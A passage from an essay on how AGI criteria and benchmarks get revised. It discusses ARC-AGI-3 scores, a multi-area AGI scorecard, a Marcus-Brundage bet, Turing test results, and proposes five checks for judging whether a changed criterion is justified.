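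If designers always build the next test from tasks that current machines fail, machines will start near zero on it, however capable they are in general. The 0.26 percent score at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 was therefore poor evidence of how far AI was from human level. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent on the test, although METR had already measured a 50 percent time horizon of 12 hours on software tasks for its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

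### Scoring AGI out of 100

Another way to avoid arguments about a single test is to combine scores from many. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors, including Marcus, defined AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They used a standard psychological theory of human abilities to divide cognition into ten equally weighted areas, such as knowledge, mathematics, working memory and vision. GPT-4 scored 27 percent overall and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

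A fixed scoresheet makes changes to the criterion easy to see, because anyone who adds an area or changes a weight has to do so openly. It also shows where a machine is weak. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, so it couldn't have scored above 90 percent however much it improved in other areas.

The total score gives a date only once a threshold is chosen. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. If the log-odds of the score kept rising at the same rate as between those two releases, the score would reach 90 percent in early 2029 and 99 percent in late 2033. Two points are far too few for a forecast, and progress has sped up since then, but they show that a scored definition narrows the argument about thresholds to the last few percent without ending it.

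Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says that Marcus helped to develop this definition, and criticizes him for shifting the debate, when Huang made his claim, to ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Marcus counts success at eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality.

The accusation is half right. Marcus didn't invent the tasks to escape a result, because he and Brundage agreed on them at the end of 2024, well before both the definition and Astra. Forrester's better objection is that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, because a test that nearly every person would fail can't show that a machine falls short of people.

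### Five checks for a revision

These arguments suggest five questions to ask when somebody changes a criterion, in either direction.

1. Was the reason for the change available before the machine passed? If critics had already published it, they can't have made it up to explain away the result.
2. Would people meet the new bar? If most people would fail, the new test is for something above human level and should say so.
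3. Does the new test predict something that the old one missed? It should identify machines that passed the old test and then fail at some task people care about.
4. Did the person who made the change say what result would satisfy them? A number and a method are best.
5. Does the old forecast still count on its old terms? A forecaster may stop caring about a test, but a prediction about it was still right or wrong.

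A revision can fail the first check and still be justified, as the student's discovery about friendship shows. It then needs to do well on the third check, because a reason that appears only after the fact and predicts nothing is an ad hoc fix. Every revision must pass the fifth check, since keeping the old score does the forecaster no harm beyond embarrassment.

### The checks applied to ARC-AGI

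ARC Prize clearly passes the first check. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that top scores would not prove AGI, and it kept that position after Astra succeeded five months later.

The ARC-AGI series passes the second test, whether people would meet the new criterion, less comfortably than its slogans suggest, because the answer depends on which people are counted. ARC Prize (2026) announced that humans score 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, but this describes people collectively. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten people tried each task, and a task qualified if at least two solved it, so a 20 percent success rate was enough when ten people tried. For ARC-AGI-3, the human baseline on each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it. About half of those players would do worse than the baseline, and players who gave up aren't counted. *Summits and Goalposts* says that OpenAI's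 o3 beat the human baseline on ARC-AGI-1 with about 80 percent, yet the two people who tried the private tasks scored 97 and 98 percent.

The next version may be harder to defend on this point. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. Few people have ever done anything innovative enough to score well on such a test.

It is uncertain whether the new versions predict anything. ARC Prize says that its earlier tests anticipated breakthroughs such as reasoning models and coding agents. Models close to human level on ARC-AGI-2 scored below 1 percent on the third version, which revealed a weakness that the second had missed. But models with low scores could still do long software tasks, and Astra, despite its near-perfect score, was less successful at office automation. ARC Prize's most specific prediction, about the number of actions,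 failed, though ARC Prize deserves credit for making a prediction that could be proved wrong.

On the fourth check, the definition implies that the series should end when nobody can find a skill that people acquire more efficiently than machines do, but ARC Prize gives no score or date at which it would stop looking. ARC Prize does well on the last check, because it still offers a prize for ARC-AGI-2 in its original format and keeps publishing results for the tests that machines have beaten.

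### The checks applied to the Turing test

After GPT-4.5 won 73 percent of its five-minute games in 2025, many people wanted a longer test with expert judges before they would be impressed. Even someone who adopted this criterion only in 2025 could point to reasons that were already public. Kurzweil and Kapor had agreed on two-hour interviews by 2002, critics of the Goostman event had complained in 2014 that a persona can cover for odd replies, and Metaculus had opened its question about a long test with expert judges in 2022.

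"It was only imitation" is a worse reason for changing the criterion, because the game has always tested imitation. The objection would be consistent coming from Shannon and McCarthy, who rejected the test in 1956, but not from a critic who accepted the test until a machine passed it.

People would usually pass under the Metaculus rule, since a perfect imitator nearly always passes if there are several confederates. The bet is harder to defend on this point, because a perfect imitator could fail a single trial almost half the time, and presumably so could a real person in the machine's place.

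Nobody has yet run the full two-hour test with expert judges, so we don't know whether it would reveal anything new. Its supporters expect machines that pass a five-minute test to fail the longer one. GPT-5 and Llama still passed a 15-minute test, which is mild evidence against that prediction, though the judges weren't experts.

Both the bet and the Metaculus question state what would count as success, so people who rely on them pass the fourth check. Anyone who relies on Vannacci's condition fails it, because no machine could meet that condition.

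Changing the criterion later doesn't change whether an old forecast was right. Turing was right that a machine would reach 30 percent, but his date of about 2000 was off by 14 years if Goostman counts and by about 25 if only the three-party results of 2025 do. Someone who predicted in 2020 that no machine would reach 50 percent in such a test before 2030 was wrong, even if they later decide that five minutes is too short.
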